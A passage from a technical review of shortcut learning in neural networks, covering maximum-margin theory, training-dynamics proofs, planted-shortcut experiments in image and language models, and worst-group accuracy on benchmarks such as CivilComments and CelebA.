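| **Margin on an unseen majority example** | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| **Margin on an unseen minority example** | −0.06 | 0.78 |

In the smaller dataset, training indefinitely would leave the model with perfect training accuracy and 0% accuracy on unseen minority examples. The larger dataset has ten times as many exceptions, which makes them harder to memorise, so the model would rely on the core feature instead. The correlation is 95% in both datasets, so in this setup the number of exceptions matters as well as their proportion.

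More data wouldn't necessarily help if the core feature were noisy. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, analysed a linear model with a noisy core feature, a much cleaner shortcut and a large number of noise features that can serve for memorisation. A classifier that relies on the core feature must then memorise every example on which the noise makes it misleading, and the number of those grows with the whole dataset. One that relies on the shortcut must memorise only the minority. For $n$ training examples, $n_{\text{min}}$ of them in the minority, the paper shows that the squared weights needed satisfy

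$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le A + B\,n_{\text{min}}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge C\,n,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ don't depend on the size of the dataset. When the minority is a small enough fraction of the data, the shortcut is the cheaper choice however large the dataset becomes. Under these conditions the paper proves that the error on the worst group is at least two thirds, whereas random guessing would give one half. Without the noise features, and with the minority weighted up to compensate for its size, the error is below one quarter. The proof assumes a minority of at most one example in 2,001, far smaller than in most benchmarks.

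The experiments in the same paper used less extreme data. The researchers trained image networks of increasing width on CelebA and gave each group equal total weight in the loss. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group test errors above 60%, even though their average test error was lower. On simulated data, replacing the shortcut with noise or making the groups equal in size removed the harm from larger models, so model size alone did not cause it.

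Weighting minority examples more heavily doesn't help in the long run because it doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. Removing majority examples does change it, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer points to memorise. A wide network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

Nagarajan and colleagues find a similar saving in the geometry of real images. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and saw that the weights had to grow as the number of training examples rose, presumably because a bigger sample contains more difficult examples. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest set of weights on the core features that gives every training example a margin of 1, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that does so for the minority alone. Because the minority is small, $w_{\text{min}}$ is much smaller too.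 The cheapest classifier then handles the majority with the shortcut and spends its core weights on the minority. For a shortcut of size 1, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert} - 1.$$

If the ratio of the two lengths is 1 to 16, the shortcut weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1, so a margin of 1 falls to zero or below. If the two lengths are nearly equal, the upper bound forces the shortcut weight towards zero. The paper calls the difference in length a geometric skew. It shows that linear models don't rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent, provided the task has a perfect core feature and meets a few other simplifying conditions.

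### The case against cross-entropy

Shortcut learning is easy to explain when the core feature is imperfect, because the shortcut then supplies information that the core feature lacks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regularised linear regression, that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the test loss on data from the training distribution. But in many tasks the core feature is enough to determine the label. When a model classifies hair colour from photographs, for instance, the hair is visible whatever the person's gender. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the loss function causes shortcut learning in such tasks.

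Their main example resembles the two-feature model with noise added. The core feature has size 1 and is always right, the shortcut has size 10 and is right 90% of the time, and 298 other inputs are random. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs and tested it on data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100% and training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, but test accuracy stayed below 40%. The model got about 90% of unseen majority examples right and about 30% of unseen minority ones.

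This model fails with 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so the failure does not require more weights than examples, contrary to what earlier accounts suggested. The maximum-margin solution provably gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough random inputs. To fit the exceptions, the model can use the sum of their random inputs, each multiplied by its label. With $d$ random inputs, this raises the margin on each exception by an amount proportional to $d$ but changes the margins on the other examples by only about $\sqrt{d}$ times a constant. A model can therefore memorise a few exceptions with comparatively little effect on the other examples, well before its weights outnumber its examples. This fits with the CelebA results, where wider networks did worse, if the extra width mainly made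 memorisation easier.

Puli and colleagues also dispute parts of the earlier theory. *Gradient Starvation* analyzes spectral decoupling under assumptions that don't hold for their linear example, yet the penalty works there. They also note that a positive shortcut weight, which Nagarajan and colleagues establish, need not cause errors. For example, the model in the 1,000-example column of the table above has a shortcut weight of 0.10 and still classifies unseen minority examples correctly.

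Their alternative is to aim for equal margins. In the two-feature model, the majority and minority margins can only be equal if the shortcut weight is zero. Cross-entropy permits unequal margins because it rewards an increase in any of them, however large they already are. The researchers therefore tried four losses that stop rewarding a margin beyond some point. One adds a penalty on the squared output, as spectral decoupling does:

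$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2.$$

On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to 69.9% when the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and from 60.7% to 67.8% when they chose settings without group labels. All four losses beat ordinary cross-entropy on CivilComments, Waterbirds and CelebA, though each figure is an average of only two runs.

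The theory predicts these gains, but limiting the size of the outputs regularises a model in several ways at once, so other explanations are possible. With ordinary cross-entropy, changing the learning rate and weight decay also moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best model had a loss of about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples, which the researchers take as a sign that a high learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing apart.

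### A shortcut that wins without memorisation

All the maximum-margin results in which the model misclassifies unseen minority examples depend on fitting the same training examples repeatedly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead gives the network a fresh batch of examples at every update. No example is repeated, so the network can't memorise exceptions, and the average training loss measures the same thing as loss on ordinary held-out data.

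Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the core feature is a combination that no linear model can represent. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the proportion of minority examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

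The network has one hidden layer of $p$ neurons. A neuron multiplies the input by its weights $w$, replaces a negative result with zero and passes it on through an output weight $a$. The network's score is the average of these contributions:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j^{\top}x).$$

Training updates both layers at once, starting from small random weights of scale $\theta$ and using learning rate $\eta$. The analysis tracks how much of each neuron's weight lies along the shortcut ($w_{\text{sp}}$) and how much lies along the useful combination of the first two inputs ($w_{\text{sig}}$).

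**Phase Ia** lasts only around $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ updates. A neuron passes on the shortcut correctly only if its shortcut weight and output weight have the same sign. If the signs differ at the start, gradient descent pushes the shortcut weight through zero so that they match.

**Phase Ib** lasts around $\log\log d/\eta$ updates. In each update the two components grow by approximately

$$\Delta |w_{\text{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta \lVert w_{\text{sig}}\rVert \lesssim \eta\left(\lVert w_{\text{sig}}\rVert + \frac{\theta\,(\log d)^{C}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

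where $C$ is a constant. Both grow like savings with compound interest, but the fixed payment into the core feature's account is smaller by a factor of around $\sqrt d$. The shortcut gets a direct push because it correlates with the label by itself. The core feature gets one only from inputs on which the first two numbers decide whether the neuron is active, and in high dimensions those are rare. By the end of this phase the network's prediction equals the third number on nearly every input.

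**Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a large positive margin, and minority examples have a negative one of about the same size. If $\bar\gamma$ is that typical size and $\psi(\bar\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\bar\gamma})$ the corresponding confidence, the shortcut grows as

$$\Delta w_{\text{sp}} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\,\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)\big).$$

Growth slows as the network becomes more confident, but stops only when its confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's reliability, $1-\lambda$. Meanwhile, the core feature almost stops growing for two reasons. The majority examples are already fitted, so their gradients are tiny, which is gradient starvation again. The large shortcut weight also determines whether most neurons are active, so the first two numbers have little effect on them.

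The main theorem covers a total of about $\log d/\eta$ updates, which would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. With high probability, at the end of that period,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}.$$

As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and zero on the minority group. An untrained network gets about half of each group right by chance, so training lowers minority accuracy while the loss on fresh data improves.

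The theorem requires the proportion of exceptions to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so that the shortcut never reaches its balance point during the training period. If the proportion stays fixed as $d$ grows, the first phase is the same, but the shortcut eventually overshoots that point and begins to shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs and found that when $\lambda$ was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR at around update 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons kept the shortcut while others learned the core feature, much as Qiu, Kuang and Goel had found in earlier experiments on Boolean functions.

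For one idealised neuron, they also calculate when the core feature should overtake the shortcut. The shortcut settles where the margin equals $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of exceptions in the data. With 5% exceptions, $\gamma^*$ is 2.94. A shortcut-only version of the two-feature model would settle at the same value. The core feature then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If it starts from a small value, it takes four to five times as long to overtake the shortcut when exceptions make up 1% of the data as when they make up 10%. The calculation ignores several smaller effects and the interactions between neurons, and they present the evidence for late learning as preliminary.

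### Features learned early and forgotten later

In *Bias in Motion* (NeurIPS 2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues describe a case in which the model abandons the shortcut almost completely. They also use fresh examples throughout, but train a linear classifier on squared error instead of cross-entropy. Their data form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. A single rule gives the correct label in both clusters, but one cluster contains more positive examples and the other more negative ones, so the cluster an example belongs to is a shortcut.

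They solve the course of training exactly for very long inputs. The classifier aligns with the shortcut and the correct rule on two different timescales:

$$\tau_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta},$$

where $v$ measures the distance between the clusters and $\Delta$ the spread within each. In their illustration $v$ is 16, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The classifier therefore learns the shortcut about 160 times as fast. It first points almost exactly along the line between the clusters, then turns away and ends up almost exactly aligned with the correct rule.

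If each cluster has its own labelling rule, the cluster that the classifier favours can change more than once during training. The classifier first does better on the cluster with more examples and less spread, then on the one with more spread, and finally on the one with the larger product of size and standard deviation, so the losses on the two clusters can cross twice. Jain and colleagues saw similar crossings when they trained small neural networks to tell whether handwritten digits were rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. Measuring performance on the groups only once, early or late in training, could therefore give the wrong idea of which group the training disadvantages.

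The loss function probably explains some of the difference between this complete forgetting and the lasting shortcut in the cross-entropy models. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot each example's target. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and training with it in the two-feature model reduces the shortcut weight only from 2.7 to 1.47.

### Which results predict a fall

Some of these analyses describe how accuracy changes during training, and others only where it ends up.

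| Analysis | Predicted accuracy on unseen minority examples | Requires memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two features by hand | Zero for hundreds of updates, then a late recovery | No |
| *Gradient Starvation* | Lower at the end of training if the weakened feature is the core one | No |
| Sagawa and colleagues; Puli and colleagues | At or below chance at the end of training | Yes |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, very rare exceptions | A fall from chance to near zero | No |
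| LaBonte and Muthukumar, more exceptions | Low at first, with a later recovery in simulations | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Low while the shortcut dominates, then a recovery | No |

The maximum-margin results predict that minority accuracy stays low, but they do not imply that it was ever higher. The XOR theorem predicts that minority accuracy falls, but only from chance and only at the start of training. None of these theorems describes a model that learns the core feature well and then loses it late in training.

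Whether accuracy falls also depends on how much the model already relies on the core feature when training starts. Suppose the two-feature model begins with a core weight of 1 and no shortcut weight, as it might if earlier training had taught it something about the task. Both margins are then +0.2, and every prediction is correct. One update moves the majority margin to +0.62 and the minority margin to −0.19, so minority accuracy drops from 100% to zero even though the loss improves from 0.60 to 0.45. If the core weight instead starts at 9 or above, training on the same data never makes the minority margin negative.

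These proofs cover linear models, two-layer networks and very wide networks close to their random starting point. None covers a pretrained network with attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. The linear results apply most closely when a developer freezes a pretrained model and trains only a new output layer. Sagawa and colleagues tested a similar setup on Waterbirds, training models on random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained image network. Among models that used up to 10,000 combinations and fitted all their training data, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%, compared with 26.6% for a model that used only 90 combinations.

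Fine-tuning all the weights can change how strongly the model represents each feature, so the sizes of 1 and 0.2 could change during training. The maximum-margin results also describe the limit of endless training, whereas a typical fine-tuning run lasts a few epochs. These analyses don't cover systematically wrong labels, such as those from a weak supervisor.

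## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut, a feature they add to the training data, to test whether a network can learn the core feature well and then lose it. They choose how often the shortcut agrees with the label, and at test time they can remove it or attach it to the wrong class while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut agrees with the label 50%, 75% or 95% of the time. At 50% the shortcut carries no information about the label, so those models serve as a baseline for the same training without a shortcut.

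Planted features are usually simpler and cleaner than natural ones. These experiments therefore show what can happen during training, but not how often it happens on ordinary data.

### A late collapse in a small network

The clearest example of a model losing a core feature comes from a very small image network. Monin sorted handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and added to each training image one coloured pixel that predicts the class perfectly. The shifted test set contains clean images, which lack this pixel. The network has two convolutional layers with three channels each, followed by a hidden layer of four units. It is large enough to learn the digits, since it reaches at least 95% accuracy when trained on clean images within the 12,000-update limit used for every run.

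In many runs, accuracy at first rose on both clean images and images with the pixel. The network must have been using the shapes of the digits during this period, because clean images contain nothing else. Accuracy on clean images then fell, while accuracy on images with the pixel stayed high. In other runs, the two accuracies diverged almost immediately.

The pixel predicts the correct label on every training image, so there are no minority examples and the loss never penalises the network for relying on it. That explains why the network doesn't recover, but not why the collapse comes late. One possible reason is that a single pixel has little effect on the scores at first, while the strokes of a digit cover many pixels. The pixel may become useful later, when the network has learned the easy digits and still has to fit the hard ones. The collapse also doesn't prove that the network forgot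 the shapes, because if the pixel comes to dominate the score, removing it could push most images into one class even though some units still respond to shape.

Monin measured both accuracies after every update and defined the gap as

$$D(t) = |A_{\text{source}}(t) - A_{\text{clean}}(t)|,$$

where $A_{\text{source}}$ is accuracy on images with the pixel. Degradation begins at the first update where the gap exceeds 5 percentage points, provided it also exceeds 5 points at 81 or more of the next 90 updates. The second condition excludes brief fluctuations. Because the threshold is low, the event marks the point where the curves separate and not the bottom of the collapse.

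### Predicting the collapse from training signals

A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't build a test set that excludes it. Monin therefore tried to predict degradation from nine quantities available during training, including the loss and accuracy on the current batch, the sizes of the gradient and the weights, and the model's average confidence. The predictor is a logistic regression that estimates whether degradation will begin within the next 200 updates. Its inputs are each quantity's current value and its mean, standard deviation and slope over the latest 100 updates.

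Monin trained the predictor only on runs that reached 75% accuracy on images with the pixel and then degraded after at least 500 updates. This leaves out runs that failed early, so the results apply to late failures. Half of the examples came from shortly before degradation and half from earlier in the same runs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Inputs to the predictor | Accuracy on new runs of the same network | Accuracy on a different architecture |
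|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, with their recent history | 71–74% | 58% |
| All nine, recent mean only | 70–71% | 61% |
| All nine, current value only | 61–63% | Not reported |
| Confidence and entropy, with their recent history | 64–67% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients, with their recent history | 63–67% | 38% |
| Number of updates so far | 50% | 50% |

Monin applied the predictors without retraining them to the second architecture, a small fully connected network. The predictor based on the sizes of weights and gradients did worse than guessing, probably because those sizes depend on the architecture. Confidence means the same thing in both networks, and the predictor that used confidence and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes) lost almost no accuracy.

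Recent history matters most for avoiding false alarms. On runs that never degraded, a predictor that saw only current values raised an alarm at 75–82% of updates. Using the mean instead cut this to 9–13%, and using all four summaries cut it to about 3%. Even at 3%, the alarm would be on for about 350 updates of a full run. Monin could not measure false alarms in the second architecture because all of its runs degraded.

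The predictor is too inaccurate to warn of failures reliably, and building it required many runs in which Monin already knew when the model failed. It still shows that training signals can contain some information about a coming failure, at least when the shortcut is perfect and the network is small.

### How a shortcut delays the core feature

When the data contain exceptions to the shortcut, learning the core feature reduces a network's training error, but the shortcut can still delay that learning. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured the delay in *Complexity Matters*, using lists of +1s and −1s as inputs. In their main setup, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and the shortcut is the product of four others. A product of more numbers is harder to learn, so they could set each feature's difficulty separately. They trained on fresh examples throughout, which rules out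 memorisation.

Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. The shortcut's reliability made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the network needed much more training time. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

A short calculation explains much of the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned to use the shortcut as well as possible, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction of exceptions. The model then gives probability $1-\lambda$ to the label that the shortcut indicates. A majority example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $\lambda$, the probability still on the wrong label, and a minority example in proportion to $1-\lambda$. Weighting these by the size of each group gives

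$$(1-\lambda)\lambda + \lambda(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a shortcut, an untrained model would give each label a probability of one half, and the corresponding figure would be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient on the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is 0.36 with 10% exceptions, 0.19 with 5% and 0.04 with 1%. The network reaches this state sooner when the shortcut is simpler, so the slow period starts earlier. A related slowdown follows from the XOR theorem, which does not require the network to have already split into separate parts.

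Networks sometimes learn the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, instead of learning the shortcut first. This happened when Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions, which a network can learn in small steps from simple parts to complex ones. An early checkpoint may therefore already contain part of the core feature.

### Finding a shortcut in the early layers

Murali and colleagues looked for signs of a shortcut inside the network rather than in its accuracy. They used prediction depth, the measure of difficulty from their experiments with stacked pictures. At each layer, they compared the network's representation of an image with those of labelled training images and took a vote among the labels of the nearest ones. The image's prediction depth is the layer after which the winning label no longer changes.

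One experiment used images of Japanese characters in ten classes and added a white patch whose position revealed the class. The patch reduced the average prediction depth from 5.25 layers to 1.06. The network trained with the patch got about 8% of the original images right, slightly worse than guessing, while the same type of network trained without it got about 98% right.

The sign appears by the second epoch. On every dataset with a harmful shortcut that they examined, an unusually large share of images already had a very low prediction depth by then. The sign also appeared for a natural shortcut in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a drain inserted to treat it. The classifier separated ill patients from healthy ones much better when the ill patients had a drain. Its area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy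 one, was 0.94 with a drain and 0.74 without.

Some core features are also easy to learn, so a low prediction depth doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits, for example, have an average depth of only 2.2. Murali and colleagues treat early peaks as suspicious when the task should be difficult, then check which parts of the image the early layers respond to. Testing only the first two epochs would probably miss a shortcut that takes over later, as the coloured pixel did in some of Monin's runs.

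### Which feature a language model learns

If two features of a text both predict the label perfectly, the training data can't determine which one a model should learn. In experiments published in August 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on such data to see which feature it learned. In one case, the model learned to separate code written in Spanish from prose written in English. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

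The researchers defined 37 features, ranging from language and formality to lying, sycophancy and the presence of a planted word. They could construct all four combinations for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair twice, once for each direction of the correlation, which gave 1,326 contests.

The model had to answer X or Y, and the researchers measured the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They averaged this over the two combinations missing from training, counting it as positive when the model followed feature $A$ and negative when it followed feature $B$. The result for each pair was close to the difference between two fixed strengths:

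$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. The researchers left out each pair in turn, estimated the strengths from all the other pairs, and predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs. A feature's performance against some features therefore predicts its performance against others. The strengths don't explain why one feature beats another, since they come from the results of the contests.

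Language was among the strongest features, as was text that replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. These weak features, especially harmful advice, became stronger in a model with 27 billion weights, but most stayed near the bottom of the ranking. When lying competed with first-person voice, a classifier labelled one test passage "not first person" with odds of about 3,000 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. If the lies in a training set also share a writing style, a developer could therefore end up with a detector for that style.

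The strengths of the cues do not fully determine which one the model learns. After training to distinguish confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones, the model classified by mood. When the researchers reversed the pairing, so that confident texts were sad and hesitant texts were happy, it classified by confidence.

When two features had similar strengths, repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. In about 40% of these near-tied runs, the model learned neither and gave the same answer to almost every text. On a balanced test set, such a model scores 50%, the same as one that relies completely on a shortcut. A developer can tell the two models apart by their accuracy on the training data, which is 50% for the constant answer and higher for the shortcut.

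The researchers reported that AI systems wrote most of the code behind these results and that nobody reviewed it in detail. Language models also generated and checked most of the text, which the researchers considered the biggest risk. They thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was correct at around 80%.

### How counterexamples help

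The same experiments also tested training data with some counterexamples, texts in which the two features disagree and the label follows the weaker one. The results depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the data. One possible explanation, based on the maximum-margin calculation in the previous section, is that exceptions are harder to memorise when there are more of them, but the experiments didn't test whether the language model was memorising.

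The researchers also added one of the two missing combinations in full. In the code example, this could be English code labelled as code. The model then classified the remaining combination correctly for 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature, and most of those failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

Counterexamples can also help after a model has already learned a shortcut. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image network learned to rely on a planted patch. The paper measures this reliance as

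$$S_{\text{shortcut}} = \Pr[f(x,\text{patch}) \ne f(x,\text{clean})],$$

the probability that adding the patch changes the prediction $f$ for image $x$. On test images from every class except cars, it was 33.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Further training on relevant counterexamples reduced it to about 10% and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. Training on similar images that lacked the patch helped much less in all five repetitions, so the improvement didn't come merely from extra training.

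### A single stray token

A shortcut can enter a dataset by accident during data cleaning. For instance, if a developer collects two classes of text from different websites, an HTML tag or a date may remain in only one class. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LoRA Users Beware* by planting tokens in one class of the training data. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains only small matrices added to a frozen model, and the rank sets their size.

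In the simplest experiment, they added a date at a random position in every training text of one class. They then added a date to each of the 25,000 test texts and counted the predictions.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

Each fine-tuned model assigned about 98 or 99% of the texts to the class in which it had seen the date, while the base model assigned 56% to class 0 and 44% to class 1. Even a rare shortcut can have a large effect. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in 1% of film reviews, and the classifier trained on them misclassified every review that paired a name with the opposite sentiment.

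A model can rely on a token when it is present and still classify ordinary texts well. When half of the examples contained one planted token, accuracy on clean texts stayed mostly flat as the rank increased, while accuracy on texts with the token rose. Mateos Salles and colleagues call the difference between these two accuracies "accuracy degradation", but it can grow even when accuracy on clean texts does not fall.

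They also tested a stronger version, in which the planted tokens amounted to 10% of the length of each affected review. The table shows the gap for a model with 22 million weights after different amounts of training.

| Updates | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 5,000 | 7.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 30,000 | 5.3 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that longer training doesn't remove the effect, but some arithmetic suggests a more favourable reading. This assumes that half of the test reviews in one class contain the tokens, as in training, and that the model gets all of those right. The tokens then affect a quarter of a balanced test set, so the gap is a quarter of the model's error rate on clean reviews of that class. A gap of 20.1 points implies an error rate of about 80%, and a gap of 5.3 points implies about 21%, which could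 be ordinary for such a small model. On these assumptions, the model relied heavily on the tokens at first and later learned to classify most reviews without them. This late recovery would be the opposite of the coloured-pixel result.

Higher ranks reduced the gap in this stronger version but increased it when the researchers planted only one token. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. On the same reviews, the gap was under one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but 12.3 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

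The researchers had language models paraphrase the texts to remove planted tokens. This reduced the success rate of manipulating the classifier from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing removed leftover markup well but often kept dates and country names, presumably because they looked like part of the content.

### When a stronger correlation does no harm

A stronger spurious correlation doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to write answers instead of choosing a class. They planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of questions.

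They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer, with two preference methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which train it on examples of good and bad answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at 10% and 90% for five of the nine patterns.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
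|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document: the preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers contain a particular word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
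| Arithmetic: every correct answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Across all nine patterns and three methods, accuracy fell by more than five points in only 4 of 27 comparisons and rose by more than ten in one. On two of the patterns, accuracy could hardly have fallen, because most models scored close to zero even at 10%.

Some of these results probably depend on whether the planted pattern appears in the input or in the answer. A classifier can use a shortcut in the input instead of the core feature to predict the label. Here, several of the patterns are in the answer, and a model can add an unnecessary word to its answer and still get the arithmetic right. The largest fall came from training the model to write "no answer", which differs from learning a shortcut because it directly teaches the model the wrong response to ordinary questions.

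The table also doesn't show that preference methods resist spurious correlations better than supervised training does. Supervised training ran for three epochs instead of one and used a learning rate four to seven times as high. Accuracy may have changed less with the preference methods because they changed the models less. Shuieh and colleagues evaluated one model for each combination of settings, so small differences could also be due to chance.

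### Accuracy during fine-tuning

Most of these language-model experiments measure only the finished model, so they can show that it relies on a shortcut but not whether an earlier checkpoint relied on the shortcut less.

For its main result, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with higher ratings, then tested it on reviews with the opposite correlation. Training on this correlation lowered the model's accuracy. Instructing the model during training to rely on the correlation recovered most of the lost accuracy, possibly because the model then used the shortcut mainly when told to. The results are averages over at least ten runs, but they also compare only final accuracy and don't show when it fell.

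Two other papers from 2025 recorded accuracy during training. *Truth over Tricks*, which comes closest to the pattern in question, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to detect misinformation about vaccines after planting features that predicted the label. It tracked training loss and test accuracy over five runs, and average test accuracy fell as training continued.

Ordinary overfitting could also lower test accuracy, but another result in the paper supports the shortcut explanation. After training on misinformation with planted sentiment, the detectors improved at classifying sentiment by up to 26.7%, though they weren't trained to do so, which shows they had learned something about the planted feature. The training curve covers one model on one dataset and averages five runs, so it can't show whether accuracy fell gradually in all of them or collapsed in a few, as in Monin's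 experiment.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests fine-tuned models on a task that requires them to accept a premise that contradicts what they learned in pretraining and reason from it. The models learned various shortcuts, and their performance differed across the three parts of the test set. Accuracy fell as training continued on only one part.

To check whether fine-tuning alone was making the model forget, the researchers trained it on a similar task that didn't contradict its existing knowledge. It quickly reached 100% test accuracy, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall in accuracy. They suggest that learning to override known facts may make forgetting worse. If so, some of the lost accuracy could come from damaged knowledge rather than a shortcut.

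## Learning curves on benchmarks with natural shortcuts

On the four standard benchmarks, longer fine-tuning sometimes lowers accuracy on the hardest group and sometimes raises it. Accuracy on this group fell most clearly on CivilComments and CelebA, in runs that compensated for unequal class sizes without removing any data.

### A fall on CivilComments

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tracked each group's validation accuracy during fine-tuning. They trained BERT for ten epochs on the two text benchmarks and a convolutional network on the two image benchmarks, using batches balanced by class on average. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. This contradicted the assumption that a model does worst on minority groups early in training, which underlies Just Train Twice, an earlier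 method for protecting those groups.

The curves are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't state how far accuracy fell. Its tables allow a rough estimate because they include results from earlier work that balanced the classes the same way but stopped training early.

| Worst-group test accuracy | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches, early stopping (earlier work) | 78.9% | 76.8% |
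| Balanced batches, full training | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| No balancing, full training | 59.1% | 44.5% |

The first two rows suggest a fall of about 17 points on CivilComments and 10 on CelebA, but the early-stopped runs used other settings, and their CelebA results had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. On CivilComments, balancing made almost no difference by the end of training. Average accuracy was little help in detecting the problem. It was 92.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but a model that labeled every comment civil would score about 89%.

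### The role of class balancing

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to the way the earlier runs had balanced the classes. They compared training without balancing to three common methods:

- Subsetting randomly discards examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws the rare class more often, so that the average batch is balanced.
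- Upweighting draws examples in their natural proportions but multiplies the loss on the rare class, by 7.85 in the case of CivilComments.

They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments and ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, on the image benchmarks, with three random seeds each. They did not use early stopping because they wanted to see the full effect of overfitting. BERT's training loss on CivilComments fell to about 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9% for the correct label. The CelebA runs used about three times the usual number of updates.

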